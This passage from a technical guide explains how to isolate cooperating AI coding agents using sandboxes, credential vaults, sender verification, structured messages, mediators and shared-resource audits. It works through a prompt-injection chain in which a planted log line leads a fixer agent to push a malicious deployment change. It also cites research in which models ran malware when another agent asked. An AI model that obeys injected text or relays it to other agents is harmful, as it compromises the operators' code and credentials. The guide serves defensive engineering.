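If the operator instead puts all three agents in one sandbox under one user account, with no inner restrictions and all three credentials in files, each agent can use every credential. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 agent-credential pairs, although the work needs only three. An attacker who takes over any one agent gets all three credentials. With separate sandboxes, there are three pairs, and one compromised agent directly exposes one credential. The difference grows with the number of agents. Ten agents with one credential each make 100 pairs in a shared sandbox and ten in separate ones.

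The count gives every credential equal weight, although some allow more harm than others. An attacker can use the log token to read customer data and the push credential to change the product. Limiting the push credential to `fix/` branches may therefore reduce the risk more than removing several of the nine pairs. The count also excludes the key that each harness uses to call its model.

Its biggest omission is the requests that agents send each other. A misled log reader cannot push code, but it can ask the fixer to. If the fixer accepts a false report and commits the code the attacker wanted, the tester runs that code, which can then use the package token. The attacker has then used all three credentials, although each agent had only one. Separate sandboxes still help, because the fixer has to accept the report first and the operator can check both the report and the commit as they pass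 between agents. The tester doesn't have to make a mistake for the attack to succeed, because its job is to run the commit.

### Using a credential without seeing it

An operator can keep long-lived secrets outside the sandbox by storing them in a vault, a service that releases secrets only for approved uses. A proxy then adds the secret to the agent's requests as they leave the sandbox.

Anthropic says it moved credentials out of the sandbox in Managed Agents because they were too easy to steal. When the credentials shared a container with model-written code, an injected instruction only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower tokens would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic didn't want to assume what an increasingly capable model can't do with a limited token.

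Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how the replacement works for credentials that programs read from environment variables. With the tester's package token, it would go like this:

1. The operator stores the token in a vault under the name `REGISTRY_TOKEN` and lists the registry as the only allowed host.
2. The platform puts a meaningless placeholder in the sandbox's `REGISTRY_TOKEN` variable.
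3. The tester's package manager sends the placeholder in a request header, as it would send the real token.
4. When the request leaves the sandbox, the proxy checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the token.

If malicious code in the commit prints the variable, it gets only the placeholder. If it sends the placeholder to the attacker's server, the placeholder arrives unchanged.

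OpenAI offers nearly the same feature for sandboxes it hosts. Its `allowed_domains` list controls where the sandbox can connect, and the credential's `allowed_hosts` list controls where the proxy will supply the secret. An operator could let the tester connect to a public documentation site without letting the package token go there. Anthropic also lets operators leave a credential unrestricted, and then the sandbox's network policy is Anthropic's only limit on where the secret can go.

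A secret can leak even through an approved host. Suppose the fixer has a token for the Git server's web interface, and the proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies as well as headers. An injected instruction could lead the fixer to post a public comment containing the placeholder, which the proxy would replace with the real token. Anthropic enables both locations by default, so the operator should set `injection_location` to headers only unless a service needs the secret in the body.

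Placeholders don't work for every service. Some programs use a secret to compute a signature instead of sending the secret itself, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a credential in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation. Other services exchange a stored secret for a temporary token, which the proxy does not hide, so code in the sandbox can read it. Anthropic recommends making that exchange outside the sandbox and storing the token in the vault.

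Hiding a credential stops an agent from copying it but not from using it. For Git, Anthropic uses the repository's token to clone the code during setup and connects the token to the local Git remote, so `git push` works without the agent handling the token. If the log reader shares that sandbox and has a shell, it can presumably run `git push` too. An operator building something similar should keep the token out of the remote's address, because Git saves that address as plain text in `.git/config`.

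After a suspected leak, replacing the secret in the vault may not be enough. Anthropic periodically reloads credentials, so a replacement reaches running sessions without a restart. An existing OpenAI sandbox keeps the old environment credential until the developer starts a new session. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault also doesn't revoke it with the service that issued it, so the operator has to revoke it there separately.

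Anthropic warns that anyone with an API key for a workspace can start a session that uses any vault in it. If that API key were in the tester's sandbox, malicious code could reach every stored credential by starting its own session.

### Tool servers and vaults in Managed Agents

In Managed Agents, each predefined agent declares its own MCP servers, but the session's vault credentials apply to every thread. In Anthropic's example, a lead agent works with a researcher, and only the researcher declares GitHub's server. The vault supplies the GitHub credential to the researcher's thread, and the lead has no access to the server. The operator could likewise declare the Git server's tools only for the fixer, so the log reader's model would have no tool for pushing code.

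Declaring MCP servers per agent divides access to MCP tools, but environment variables have no such per-agent declaration. The placeholder is in the sandbox, which all the agents share. Anthropic does not state it, but it follows that a log reader with a shell could send a request containing the fixer's placeholder and have the proxy fill in the real secret.

Inline agents, which the parent defines while it works, weaken the division further. They have no saved definition, so they use the MCP servers of the agent that runs the session. If the parent can reach the Git server, so can any inline agent it creates just to read logs. To allow only listed agents, the operator has to disable inline agents separately for delegation and for workflows, and list at least one agent for each. This is easy to miss when updating an older configuration, because the previous `coordinator` type allowed only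 listed agents, while the new type turns on both inline agents and workflows unless the operator disables them in the same update.

### Permissions that child agents inherit

A child agent can also inherit its parent's permission to act without asking. In Claude Code, a child's definition can set a permission mode, but Anthropic explains that the parent's mode decides whether the setting counts:

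| Parent's mode | Child's mode |
|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | Same as the parent's, whatever the child's definition sets |
| `plan` (read-only) | `plan` |
| `default` or `dontAsk` | The child's own setting, except `bypassPermissions`; the parent's mode if the child has no setting |

If a user starts the parent in `bypassPermissions` so that the fixer doesn't keep stopping for approval, the log reader also works without approval, even if its definition specifies `default`. Anthropic warns that children may behave in less constrained ways than the main agent, and that this mode gives them full access to the system. Teammates in an agent team similarly start with the lead's mode, unless that mode is `dontAsk`, and the user can change a teammate's mode only after it has started.

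The operator can still restrict one child through its list of tools. A log reader with only `Read`, `Grep` and `Glob` has no shell, so it cannot run `git push` in any mode. If it needs a shell, blocking only `git push` is harder. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`. But a deny rule in the settings covers the whole session, so it would also stop the fixer from pushing. Adding `Bash(git push *)` to the child's own list of forbidden tools removes its entire shell.

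A hook in the child's definition can check each command and block only `git push`, but removing the log reader's shell is safer. The hook checks only the command's text, so a script that calls `git push` can get past it. If the definition comes from the project's folder, Claude Code also skips its hooks until the user has trusted that folder. Starting an unattended `claude -p` session does not establish that trust, so the child runs without the hook, and only the debug log records the problem.

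Codex treats child agents much the same way. OpenAI says child agents inherit the parent's sandbox policy, and a developer can make an individual child read-only. But when Codex starts a child, it reapplies choices the user made during the session, such as `--yolo`, which turns off approvals and sandboxing. Those choices override the defaults in the child's definition. In both products, a parent's looser settings can override a child's stricter ones. A log reader that needs less access than the fixer should therefore run in a sandbox that the operator restricts from outside.

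### Red Hat's metrics, logs and runbooks

In July 2026, the software company Red Hat published a design for a similar problem, in which checkout is down and an agent has to consult performance metrics, application logs and runbooks (instructions and reports from past incidents). A single agent would need access to all three, and an attacker who misled it through a log entry would get that access too. Sandboxing that agent wouldn't help, because the sandbox would have to allow all three connections.

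Red Hat therefore uses three agents, each in its own OpenShell sandbox. The metrics agent can connect to the metrics server, the log agent to the log server, and the runbook agent to neither. All three can reach the internal company server that runs their model, Qwen3-8B. A supervising Claude model in Anthropic's cloud assigns the tasks. For each task, a program called `dispatch.py` creates a sandbox, installs the agent's software, sets the network policy and runs the agent. It then returns the agent's printed summary and deletes the sandbox, along with any credentials and data left in it.

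The division also keeps customer data away from the supervisor. The log agent can report that an error occurred 3,400 times at line 142 of `PaymentProcessor.java` without sending the customers' requests. A task that names a customer's email address still reveals it to Anthropic, so Red Hat recommends describing tasks by service and time.

Red Hat ran the whole process on a cluster with simulated data. The proxy refused a connection to the model server before the policy allowed it and accepted the connection afterwards. This confirms that the policy took effect, but not that it would withstand an attacker. Each network rule also names a program, so only Python can use the connection, but injected code could run in Python too. The published commands add permitted addresses without removing access to the public package index, which the sandbox could reach during installation, so an operator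 who copies them should check that this access is blocked.

The supervisor needs at least as much care as the three agents because it starts `dispatch.py` through a general shell tool in the environment that creates the sandboxes and sets their policies. Unless the operator limits that tool to `dispatch.py`, a supervisor misled by a log summary could try to use it to loosen a policy.

### Identifying senders in one sandbox

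The `from` field in a message is ordinary text, so any process that can write to the fixer's mailbox file can put `log-reader` in it. The receiver needs evidence of the sender's identity that the sender cannot forge.

Inside one sandbox, the kernel can provide some evidence of who sent a message. When a process connects to a Unix socket, the receiver can ask the kernel for that process's ID, user and group. These are the values at the time of the connection, according to the Linux manual as quoted in pkg.go.dev's *peercred* (2025). If the process then hands the open connection to another program, the receiver still sees the original process's details.

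User IDs identify a message's sender more reliably than process IDs. The FreeBSD manual warns against looking up a sender's process ID to make a security decision, because the sender may have exited and the system may have given its number to a new process. If each agent has its own operating-system user, a local message service can treat user 1001 as the log reader and user 1002 as the fixer, even if a message names a different sender.

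Claude Code combines several kinds of evidence. On macOS and Linux, it restricts a session's inbox socket to the user who runs the session. On Windows, a sender must present a key that only that user can read. Claude Code also tries to recognise messages from the session's own child processes, such as a hook reporting a result, because it normally delivers those without asking. Anthropic documents how well this works on each system:

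| System | Process evidence |
|---|---|
| Linux | Works even after the child process has exited |
| macOS | Works only while the child process is running |
| Container where Claude Code is process 1 | None |
| Windows | None |

When Claude Code lacks process evidence, it relies on a token that it gives the session's hooks and shell commands in an environment variable. On Linux, another agent under the same user account can usually read that variable, so the token is weak evidence when several agents share a container.

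These checks identify a session or a user account, but not always the individual agent. If a child agent writes to another session, its message arrives under the parent session's name, and only the message's text identifies the child. A reply goes to the parent's conversation. If one session runs both the log reader and a metrics reader, the fixer cannot verify which of them sent a report.

### Identifying senders across sandboxes

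Two sandboxes may both have a user 1000, so a user ID from one doesn't identify a sender in the other. The sender has to authenticate over the network instead. In the simplest arrangement, the operator gives each harness its own key for the broker. The broker then sets the `from` field based on the key used to open the connection and ignores any sender named in the message. If all the agents used one key, the broker could verify only that one of them had sent the message.

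A fixed key is another long-lived secret in or near the sandbox. With workload identity, the platform gives a running program a short-lived certificate after checking facts about it, such as its container image or service account. SPIFFE, an open standard for these identities, would give the log reader a name like `spiffe://example.com/log-reader`. The broker and the log reader's harness can each present a certificate when they connect, so the harness can also verify that it has reached the real broker. A certificate identifies a program only as specifically as the platform's checks do, so two agents that share a sandbox and a user account can usually obtain the same one.

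A delegated token can show on whose behalf an agent is acting, which an identity alone doesn't. With OAuth token exchange, a standard way of trading one access token for another, the fixer's harness could exchange a token from a user named Dana for a narrower one. The new token could name both Dana and the fixer, allow a push only to `fix/m-7f3`, and expire after ten minutes. The Git server could then refuse the fixer's pushes to any other branch.

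Short-lived tokens can also be stored in vaults. Scalekit's *claude managed agents*, documentation from an authentication vendor, describes creating a one-hour token for a single user and storing it in an Anthropic vault, so the agent never handles it. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a token, but a misled agent can still misuse it before it expires.

### A verified sender and an unsafe request

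Suppose the broker has verified that message `m-7f3` comes from the log reader, and nobody has altered it on the way. In it, the log reader repeats an injected recommendation to change the deployment script. The message passes every identity check because the log reader wrote it, but those checks don't show where the recommendation came from or whether it is correct.

Red Hat's design has a similar weakness in the key that its worker uses to collect tasks from Anthropic and return results. The key cannot create sessions or reach other environments, but according to Red Hat, someone who steals it from a sandbox can submit false results to an active session. Those results would arrive with a valid key, so the supervisor would have no reason to doubt their origin.

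Proving who sent a message doesn't establish the user's permission either. Dana's token authorizes the fixer to push to one branch for ten minutes, but she may never have seen the patch. Claude Code never counts a message from another session as the user's consent, even when one person runs both sessions.

Verifying senders still prevents other processes from posing as the log reader and shows the operator which agent sent the bad report. The operator can then revoke the log reader's identity without interrupting the tester, but the fixer may already have pushed the change.

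## Deciding what a message from another agent may cause

The fixer needs the log reader's reports and acts on them with its own credential, so the operator has to limit what a report can lead the fixer to do.

### From a log line to a push

In the running example, the attack goes like this:

1. A visitor's page request puts a sentence in the error log that recommends a new line for the deployment script.
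2. The log reader searches the log, and the sentence enters its conversation with the other results.
3. The log reader mistakes the sentence for part of the diagnosis. Its report says that the deployment script lacks a line and that the fixer should add it.
4. The broker verifies that the report comes from the log reader and delivers it.
5. The fixer finds the recommendation plausible, edits the script and pushes the commit.
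6. Someone merges the branch, and the next deployment runs the new line.

The log reader couldn't change the repository, but it got the change made by asking the fixer. From step 3 on, the visitor's sentence is also in the log reader's own words, so the fixer can't tell where it came from.

In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy called a program in the fixer's position a confused deputy. His example was a compiler with permission to write to a system directory, which held both the compiler's usage statistics and the billing file. A user without access to that directory told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name. The compiler used its own authority to carry out the request and overwrote the bills.

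Hardy's remedy was for the user to hand over the permission with the file name, so that the compiler would use the user's authority for the user's file. This doesn't apply directly to the fixer, because the log reader has no push permission to hand over. The log reader's report can only be information, and the authority for a repair has to come from the task the operator gave the fixer, such as "repair faults in the application code". That task covers line 88 of `checkout.js` but not the deployment script.

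The log reader can therefore cause any action its own permissions allow, plus any action the fixer would take in response to a message the log reader can send. If the log reader can send any text and the fixer follows any plausible request, that includes everything the fixer can do. The operator can reduce this set of actions by restricting which messages the log reader can send or which actions the fixer can take in response.

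### How readily models obey other agents

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models follow another agent more readily than a user. They gave an agent a terminal and tried to make it run a command that installed malware. The command came from the user, from a document the agent looked up, or from a second agent that had read such a document. They tried each of six prompts up to three times and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked.

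The published figures changed considerably between versions of the paper. The last column gives approximate counts, added up from the detailed results for all 108 combinations of model and prompt in the current version.

| Source of the command | Vulnerable models, earlier version (17 models) | Vulnerable models, current version (18 models) | Successful combinations, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
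| User | 41.2% | 94.4% | 80 of 108 |
| Document | 52.9% | 83.3% | 63 of 108 |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% | 88 of 108 |

Requests from another agent worked on the most models in both versions. But in the current version, a single model, Llama 4, accounts for the difference between 94.4% and 100%. Across all combinations, the success rate rises only from about 74% for requests from a user to 81% for requests from another agent.

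The difference was larger than average in models that usually refused users. Claude Opus 4 ran the malware for two of the six prompts when a user sent them and for five when another agent did. Llama 4 ran it for none of the prompts when they came from a user and for four when they came from another agent. However, one prompt worked on about 15 models when it came from a user and on only about nine when it came from another agent.

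The set-up may explain part of the difference. The researchers wrote in the receiving agent's system prompt that other agents invoke it to complete operations, which in effect told it to accept their requests. They did not test an agent whose instructions describe other agents' reports as unverified. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't show how current models behave.

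The researchers also tested three of the models with narrower tools. One tool was meant only to check whether a network address responds. When another agent sent the request, each model passed the address to the tool and left out the malicious command, so the attack failed. The attack succeeded when the command came from a user or a document, because the models passed on the whole text and the tool let the extra command run. With a file-search tool that can also start other programs, all three models ran the malware for another agent. A safe tool therefore has to check its input itself and offer no way to start other programs.

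The user often had no sign that anything was wrong. In most two-agent runs, the system also answered the user's original question correctly.

### Instructions that spread

An injected instruction can tell an agent to repeat it to other agents. Lee and Tiwari demonstrated such self-copying prompts in 2024. According to Lupinacci and colleagues, that work showed that the prompts could lead to data theft, fraud and system-wide disruption, and that more capable models carried out the attacks more effectively. The spread in those tests depended partly on the agents' surroundings, so the tests don't measure how well a prompt travels through messages alone.

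In the example, the log reader could copy the instruction into its report, the fixer could copy it into a commit message, and the tester could read it there and quote it in the test results. Deleting the log reader's sandbox would not end the attack, because the text would remain in the repository's history. After an incident, the operator has to search the messages, reports and commits that the misled agent produced, and restart any agent that read them.

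### Labels on messages

The simplest defence is to tell the receiving model where a message came from. Claude Code does this for messages between sessions, so the fixer's model is told that the log reader, not the user, wrote the report. A label can prompt the model to check a request, but only if the model takes the label into account. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to older attacks on programs that mix code and data. A language model receives instructions, data and labels as text, and any of that text can influence what it does next. Lupinacci and colleagues say that labelling agents' messages is not enough on its own.

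A sender label also names only the last agent in the chain. To record the origin, the harness can mark the log reader as exposed to outside text as soon as it opens a log, then add that mark to everything the log reader sends. A program can then act on the mark. The Git server, for example, could require a person's approval for any commit the fixer made after reading a marked message.

Such marks spread quickly. The fixer becomes marked when it reads its first report, and the tester when it reads the fixer's commit message. Soon every action needs approval, so the operator needs a check that can safely remove the mark, such as a program that reduces a report to a few fixed values.

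### Consent passed on by another agent

An agent may report that a user, Dana, agreed to a change in the deployment script. That agent could have invented the approval, misunderstood Dana or copied the claim from a log line. Even if Dana did approve a change, she may have seen a different version of it.

The fixer should therefore never treat a message as the user's consent. If an action needs approval, a program should ask Dana directly, show her the exact change and record the commit's hash with her answer. The Git server can then accept only that commit. If the fixer edits the script again, the hash changes and the program has to ask again.

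Anthropic applies the same principle to messages between Claude Code sessions, but only some of its rules are built into the program. The others are instructions that the model has to follow.

| Rule | What upholds it |
|---|---|
| A message cannot answer a pending permission prompt | The program |
| A command in a message, such as `/compact`, does not run | The program |
| An action that a message asks for needs the receiving session's usual permissions | The program |
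| The receiver does not change permission settings, `CLAUDE.md` or other configuration because another session asked | An instruction to the model |
| The sender does not ask another session for an action that its own session blocked | An instruction to the model |

The last two rules address the confused deputy problem most directly, but an injected instruction could lead a model to break either of them. If the log reader's session blocks `git push`, only the model's obedience to the rule stops it from asking the fixer to push instead. An operator can protect the configuration files in other ways, such as mounting them read-only from outside the sandbox.

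The rule about permissions also depends on how the user started the receiving session. The fixer can edit the deployment script without asking anyone if the session skips permission prompts, and usually also if it is in `acceptEdits` mode, which approves file edits automatically.

### An approval without a review

In Claude Code's agent teams, if the lead is in plan mode when it starts a teammate, the teammate can only read until it has finished a plan. It then sends the lead a plan approval request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code approves this request as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing the plan, and the teammate then leaves plan mode and starts work.

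The step makes the teammate plan before it edits, and its edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts. But the word "approved" in the session's records doesn't mean that anyone checked the fixer's plan for an injected change to the deployment script. To get an actual review, the operator can have a read-only agent write the plan to a file and start the fixer only after a person has read it.

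### Holding or refusing messages

A harness can also keep a message out of the receiver's conversation. Besides `accept`, Claude Code's `crossSessionInbound` setting has the values `hold`, which sets messages aside, and `refuse`, which drops them. If no value applies, Anthropic bases the decision on whether each session skips permission prompts:

| Receiving session | Sender says that it skips prompts | Sender does not say so |
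|---|---|---|
| Asks for permission | Held | Delivered |
| Skips permission prompts | Delivered | Held |

The default prevents a loosely supervised session and a supervised one from messaging each other without the user's knowledge. It gives little protection when neither session is supervised. If the log reader and the fixer both skip prompts, the fixer can receive the report and act on it without a person approving either step.

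Sessions in `auto`, `acceptEdits` and `dontAsk` modes also count as sessions that ask for permission, so they normally receive messages without a hold. An operator who puts the fixer in `acceptEdits` mode and wants to see reports first has to set `hold` explicitly.

When the default holds a message, Claude Code opens a dialog with the sender's name and a preview. Approving the message delivers all of it, but the preview might show "Fault found in checkout" and omit a recommendation further down. The user should read the full text before letting the fixer act on it.

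A user who has to approve every message soon gets tired of it, and if the log reader sends 40 routine reports a day, the user may start approving them without reading them. If the system asks only about risky actions, such as a change to the deployment script, the user gets fewer questions and has a specific action to judge in each one.

`refuse` suits agents that don't need messages. The tester can get its commit and return its results through one script. The operator can deny the log reader the `SendMessage` tool, so that its final report is the only text it sends, but this also stops it from sending follow-up messages to its own child agents. The fixer has to receive reports, and the setting doesn't distinguish between senders. If the fixer should accept the tester's messages but have the log reader's checked first, a broker has to apply that rule.

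### Classifiers

A classifier is a program, often another language model, that estimates whether a text contains an injected instruction. The operator can run one on each message and hold any it flags.

Lupinacci and colleagues consider model-based filters useful but warn that attackers can find new wordings that get past them. Zhang and colleagues also list injection detection among the defences that offer limited protection. Messages between coding agents are particularly hard to classify because they legitimately contain instructions. For example, "Add this line to the deployment script" is a normal request from another agent, and a filter can't detect from the sentence alone that a website visitor suggested it.

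The same sentence is easier for the classifier to flag between the log and the log reader, because a requested web address has no good reason to contain advice about deployment.

False alarms matter because most messages are harmless. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains an injection, and the classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags about 9.5 of the 10 injections and about 200 harmless messages. A user who reviews the flagged messages will find only one injection in every 22, and about one injection in 20 will still get through unflagged.

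### Messages with fixed fields

Instead of judging free text, the operator can give the log reader no way to send it. In a structured message, each field accepts only certain values, and a program rejects everything else. A fault report could look like this:

```
{"id": "m-7f3", "type": "fault_report",
 "file": "checkout.js", "line": 88,
 "error": "ROUNDING"}
```

The log reader's model chooses the file, the line and the error code, and its harness adds the rest. The broker then checks the message:

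1. `type` must be `fault_report`, the only type the log reader may send.
2. `file` must be on a list of application source files in the current commit. The list leaves out the deployment script and instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`.
3. `line` must be a whole number no greater than the file's length.
4. `error` must be one of 20 codes.
5. The message must contain no other fields.

With 300 files of up to 2,000 lines each, the log reader can send at most 300 × 2,000 × 20 = 12 million different reports. Each carries about 24 bits of information, as much as three letters of plain text. The report has no field for recommending a deployment change or copying an instruction to the next agent.

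The fields must not contain or link to free text. In the earlier fault report, the message named a file and a line but also linked to `report.md`. If the fixer opens that report, it reads whatever the log reader wrote, and the strict fields no longer protect it. A `note` field creates the same problem because the fixer reads free text there too. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a flight search tool returns its results with an injected note that tells a travel agent program to pay $500 to an attacker.

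Checking only a message's format isn't enough. Claude Code validates the entries in its team mailboxes, but a valid entry can still hold any text. Messages between independent Claude Code sessions are always plain text, so an operator who wants fixed fields there has to enforce them with another program.

Fixed fields limit what the log reader can say but don't make its reports true. A misled log reader can still report a rounding error on a correct line. The fixer should reproduce the fault with a failing test before it edits anything, and close the report if it can't.

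The operator can also check the fixer's actions, whatever message led to them. For example, the Git server can reject any push from the fixer that changes the deployment script. Lupinacci and colleagues propose a similar check for tool calls, in which a separate program analyses each command before it runs. These checks still work if an instruction reaches the fixer by another route, such as a comment in the source code.

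### A mediator between isolated agents

A mediator is a trusted program through which all messages between isolated agents must pass. IsolateGPT, a 2024 design by Wu, Roesner and colleagues, uses one in assistants that run apps from different developers. Each app runs in isolation with its own language model. Apps can work together only through a central hub, so a misled app cannot message another directly. The hub passes on messages in a defined format and asks the user for permission.

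AgentSandbox, the proposal by Zhang and colleagues, also separates an agent that keeps the user's data from agents that deal with outsiders. It handles a task in five steps:

1. A persistent agent, which holds the user's long-term profile, receives the request.
2. A data minimiser selects the information that the task needs.
3. A new, temporary agent receives only that information and does the work.
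4. A firewall checks everything that passes between the temporary agent and outside services. It turns incoming content into a structured form and blocks messages that break fixed rules.
5. A response filter checks the result before the persistent agent sees it. The system then deletes the temporary agent.

The log reader would make a good temporary agent. If the operator starts a new one for each incident and deletes it afterward, an instruction injected into its conversation won't carry over in the log reader to later incidents. Its result still reaches the fixer during the current incident, so the response filter has to stop any instruction in that result.

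An operator can rely on some parts of AgentSandbox more than others. The firewall follows fixed rules. The data minimiser and response filter follow policies that the system writes as prompts and adjusts based on how well earlier tasks went. This saves the user from writing a rule for every situation, but a model following a prompt can misjudge cleverly worded text. A fixed format is therefore safer for messages from the log reader to the fixer.

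A mediator is also an attractive target, because it receives every message and controls which ones pass. It should hold no push credential. If it uses a model, a fixed program should make the final decision.

### What strict formats cost

Many developers use language models because the models can handle situations nobody planned for. The log reader can't use one file, one line and one of 20 codes to describe a fault that involves three files or appears only when two services restart together. Users may also avoid a system that keeps rejecting useful messages, or turn off its checks.

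Free text can help agents coordinate. It did when Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's task, but neither agent in those tests read text from outsiders. Free text between two such agents is less risky than a report from an agent that has just read public logs.

The measured drawbacks of mediation are moderate. Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the running time for three-quarters of the queries they tested, and lost no functionality. Zhang and colleagues report that AgentSandbox kept its usefulness high in tests with and without attacks. Both groups tested systems they had designed themselves, and both studied personal assistants. Their results don't show how many software faults a fixer would fail to repair if it could read only fixed fields.

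An operator can measure that before switching. The company could take 100 past incidents, have the log reader describe each one in the strict format, and compare the fixer's success with its success on full reports. It should also plant harmless test instructions in some of the logs and count how often the fixer follows them with each type of report. It can then weigh any drop in successful repairs against any drop in followed instructions.

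Faults that don't fit the format can still be repaired. The log reader can send the code `OTHER`, which makes the broker hold the case for a person, who reads the full report and writes the fixer's task. The fixer therefore still never reads text from an agent that has read the logs. If 10 of the 100 incidents need this, the company pays for ten reviews.

A temporary agent can handle some of these cases without a person. It reads the full report in a sandbox that has no push credential and answers fixed questions, such as which files are involved and whether the fault follows a restart. The broker accepts only file names from its list and the words "yes" or "no". An injected instruction can still make the temporary agent give a wrong answer, but the agent can't pass a new instruction to the fixer.

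## Checking that separate sandboxes are really separate

The broker in the example accepts only short reports with fixed fields from the log reader. This protects the fixer only if the log reader has no other way to reach it. If both sandboxes mount the same storage bucket, the log reader can save a page of free text there and the fixer can open it, even though the sandboxes otherwise have separate files and networks.

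The same can happen through any service that two sandboxes can both use. If one sandbox can write to the service and the other can read from it, it can carry messages, whatever the operator installed it for.

In May 2026, attackers used a shared package cache this way against TanStack, an open-source software project. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that an outsider's code ran in one of the project's automated jobs and put altered packages in a cache. The release job, which had permission to publish, later loaded them. The attackers published 84 malicious package files under TanStack's name. Each file had a valid signed record naming the correct repository and release job, so checking the signature would not have exposed the attack.

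SLSA is a framework for grading how securely software is built. At Build Level 3, a build must not be able to put false entries in another build's cache or influence the environment of a later build. Under SLSA's guidance, operators should also treat shared caches as a trust boundary.

### The confinement problem

Long before AI agents, Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Even if the program can't access the customer's other files, it may be able to write the data somewhere its owner can read. For example, it could put the data in a temporary file, which its owner could copy before the program deletes it.

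Lampson distinguished such storage from legitimate outputs, such as the bill for using the program, and from covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. The program's effect on the computer's speed is a covert channel.

Operators should check storage first, because the fixer might open a file in a shared bucket as part of its normal work and follow an instruction in it. A covert channel, by contrast, works only if the receiver knows how to read the signal.

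Lampson also required that a confined program keep nothing between calls, and that any program it calls be either trusted or confined too. This applies to a package cache that the sandboxes share, so the operator must either trust the cache to keep their data apart or restrict what it can pass between them.

Lampson called total isolation "quite impractical", and an agent that could not reach its model would be useless. He suggested a less demanding alternative, which is to limit how much information gets through. A bill in a restricted format, for example, might carry only a few bits or tens of bits. The 24-bit fixed-field fault report is based on the same idea.

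### Listing what each sandbox can read and write

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, published in 1983, describes a systematic way to look for such routes. The analyst lists the shared resources in a table and marks which operations can read or change each one. An operator can adapt the method to sandboxes:

1. List every service that at least two sandboxes can use.
2. Record which sandboxes can read from each service and which can write to it.
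3. Remove any access that the agents' tasks don't require.
4. Place a harmless marker from one sandbox and look for it in the others. Do this for each sandbox in turn.
5. Repeat the check after every configuration change.

In the second step, the operator should check the permissions actually in force. Kemmerer warns that a table based on a written description of a system cannot reveal every channel, so he recommends checking the finished code as well.

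Suppose the company created all three sandboxes from one template, so they have more access than they need. In the table, each arrow points from the access the operator finds to the access the task requires.

| Service | Log reader | Fixer | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package cache | Read, write → none | Read, write → read | Read, write → read |
| Git server | Read code, post comments → none | Read, write → read, write to `fix/` branches | Read code, post comments → none |
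| Storage bucket | Read, write → write to `reports/` | Read, write → read `results/` | Read, write → write to `results/` |
| Vendor account | Send, receive → none | Send, receive → none | None |

At first, each of the three sandboxes can leave data for the other two in the cache, on the Git server and in the bucket, which makes six direct routes through each service. The vendor account adds two more, one in each direction between the log reader and the fixer, for a total of 20. After the operator removes the unneeded access, the only direct route left is through the bucket, where the tester writes its results and the fixer reads them. The log reader's full reports stay in `reports/` for a person to read.

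Calling a login to the Git server "read-only" can be too vague. A login that cannot change code may still be able to post comments, which the fixer might read. Kemmerer's method is more precise because it splits each resource into attributes. For example, one process might see only whether a file is locked, while another sees only its size.

The table also leaves out indirect routes. The tester no longer has access to the Git server, but a script still copies the fixer's commits into the tester's sandbox. If the script also copies unmerged code to the log reader, text could travel from the tester's results into a commit by the fixer, and from there to the log reader. To find such chains, Kemmerer traces each change back to the information read by the operation that made it, and repeats this until no new links appear. The operator can break this chain by giving the log reader only code that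 a person has reviewed.

### A vendor account that joins two sandboxes

A shared vendor account can link two sandboxes, and it is easy to overlook because it isn't part of either one. If the log reader and the fixer are Claude Code sessions on different machines, using the same claude.ai account with Remote Control on, Anthropic's relay links them even if the operator has blocked all direct connections between the machines. A network rule may not prevent this, because each sandbox usually has to reach the vendor's servers to use its model.

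This route can also appear without any change to the operator's settings, because Anthropic turns cross-session messaging on by default in versions of Claude Code that support it. An operator who updates from an older version should therefore repeat the check, as they would after adding an agent or mounting a new folder.

### Placing a marker and looking for it

A marker is a random string that would not otherwise occur, such as `marker-tester-k4v9q2`. It should contain no instruction, in case an agent reads it.

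Docker's *Comparing Different Approaches to Sandboxing* (2026) includes a simple test of whether two sandboxes are separate. The author started a container in one Docker sandbox, then listed the containers in that sandbox and in a second one. The container appeared only in the first, which supports Docker's claim that each sandbox has its own Docker engine, the program that manages containers. The test didn't check whether the sandboxes share a bucket or an account.

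In the example, the operator would run a script in the tester's sandbox, using the agent's user account and credentials. The script tries to write a different marker to each service, including those where it should have no write access. Scripts in the other two sandboxes then search for the markers in the files and services they can reach. To test the vendor account, the operator would ask one agent to message the other, since the message goes through the harness.

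The fixer should find the marker in `results/`, which confirms that the search works. If it doesn't, the operator should fix the search first. If the log reader also finds the marker, its sandbox can still read more of the bucket than the table allows.

The script should also try to write without using the agent's normal program. For example, the build tool Bazel has a setting that stops it from uploading its build results to a shared cache. VirtusLab's *Securing a Shared Remote Cache* points out that this setting only changes how Bazel behaves, so it is not an authorisation barrier. Another program with the same credential could still write to the cache if the server permits it. Separate folder names also give no protection unless the server enforces access rules for each folder.

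The operator should search again after each agent's next run, because a cache may deliver a file long after another sandbox wrote it. After the test, the operator should delete the markers.

### Why a missing marker does not prove separation

An unexpected marker proves that a route exists between the sandboxes. If the search finds none, there may still be a route that the test didn't cover, or the marker may have arrived in a form the search couldn't recognise.

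For instance, a service might compress the marker, so a text search would miss it. The fixer's session might drop incoming messages even though the vendor account can still relay them. A route might open only when a build fails and a backup server takes over. The operator may also have forgotten a service. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Kemmerer says his own method can increase confidence that an analyst has found all the channels but does not guarantee it.

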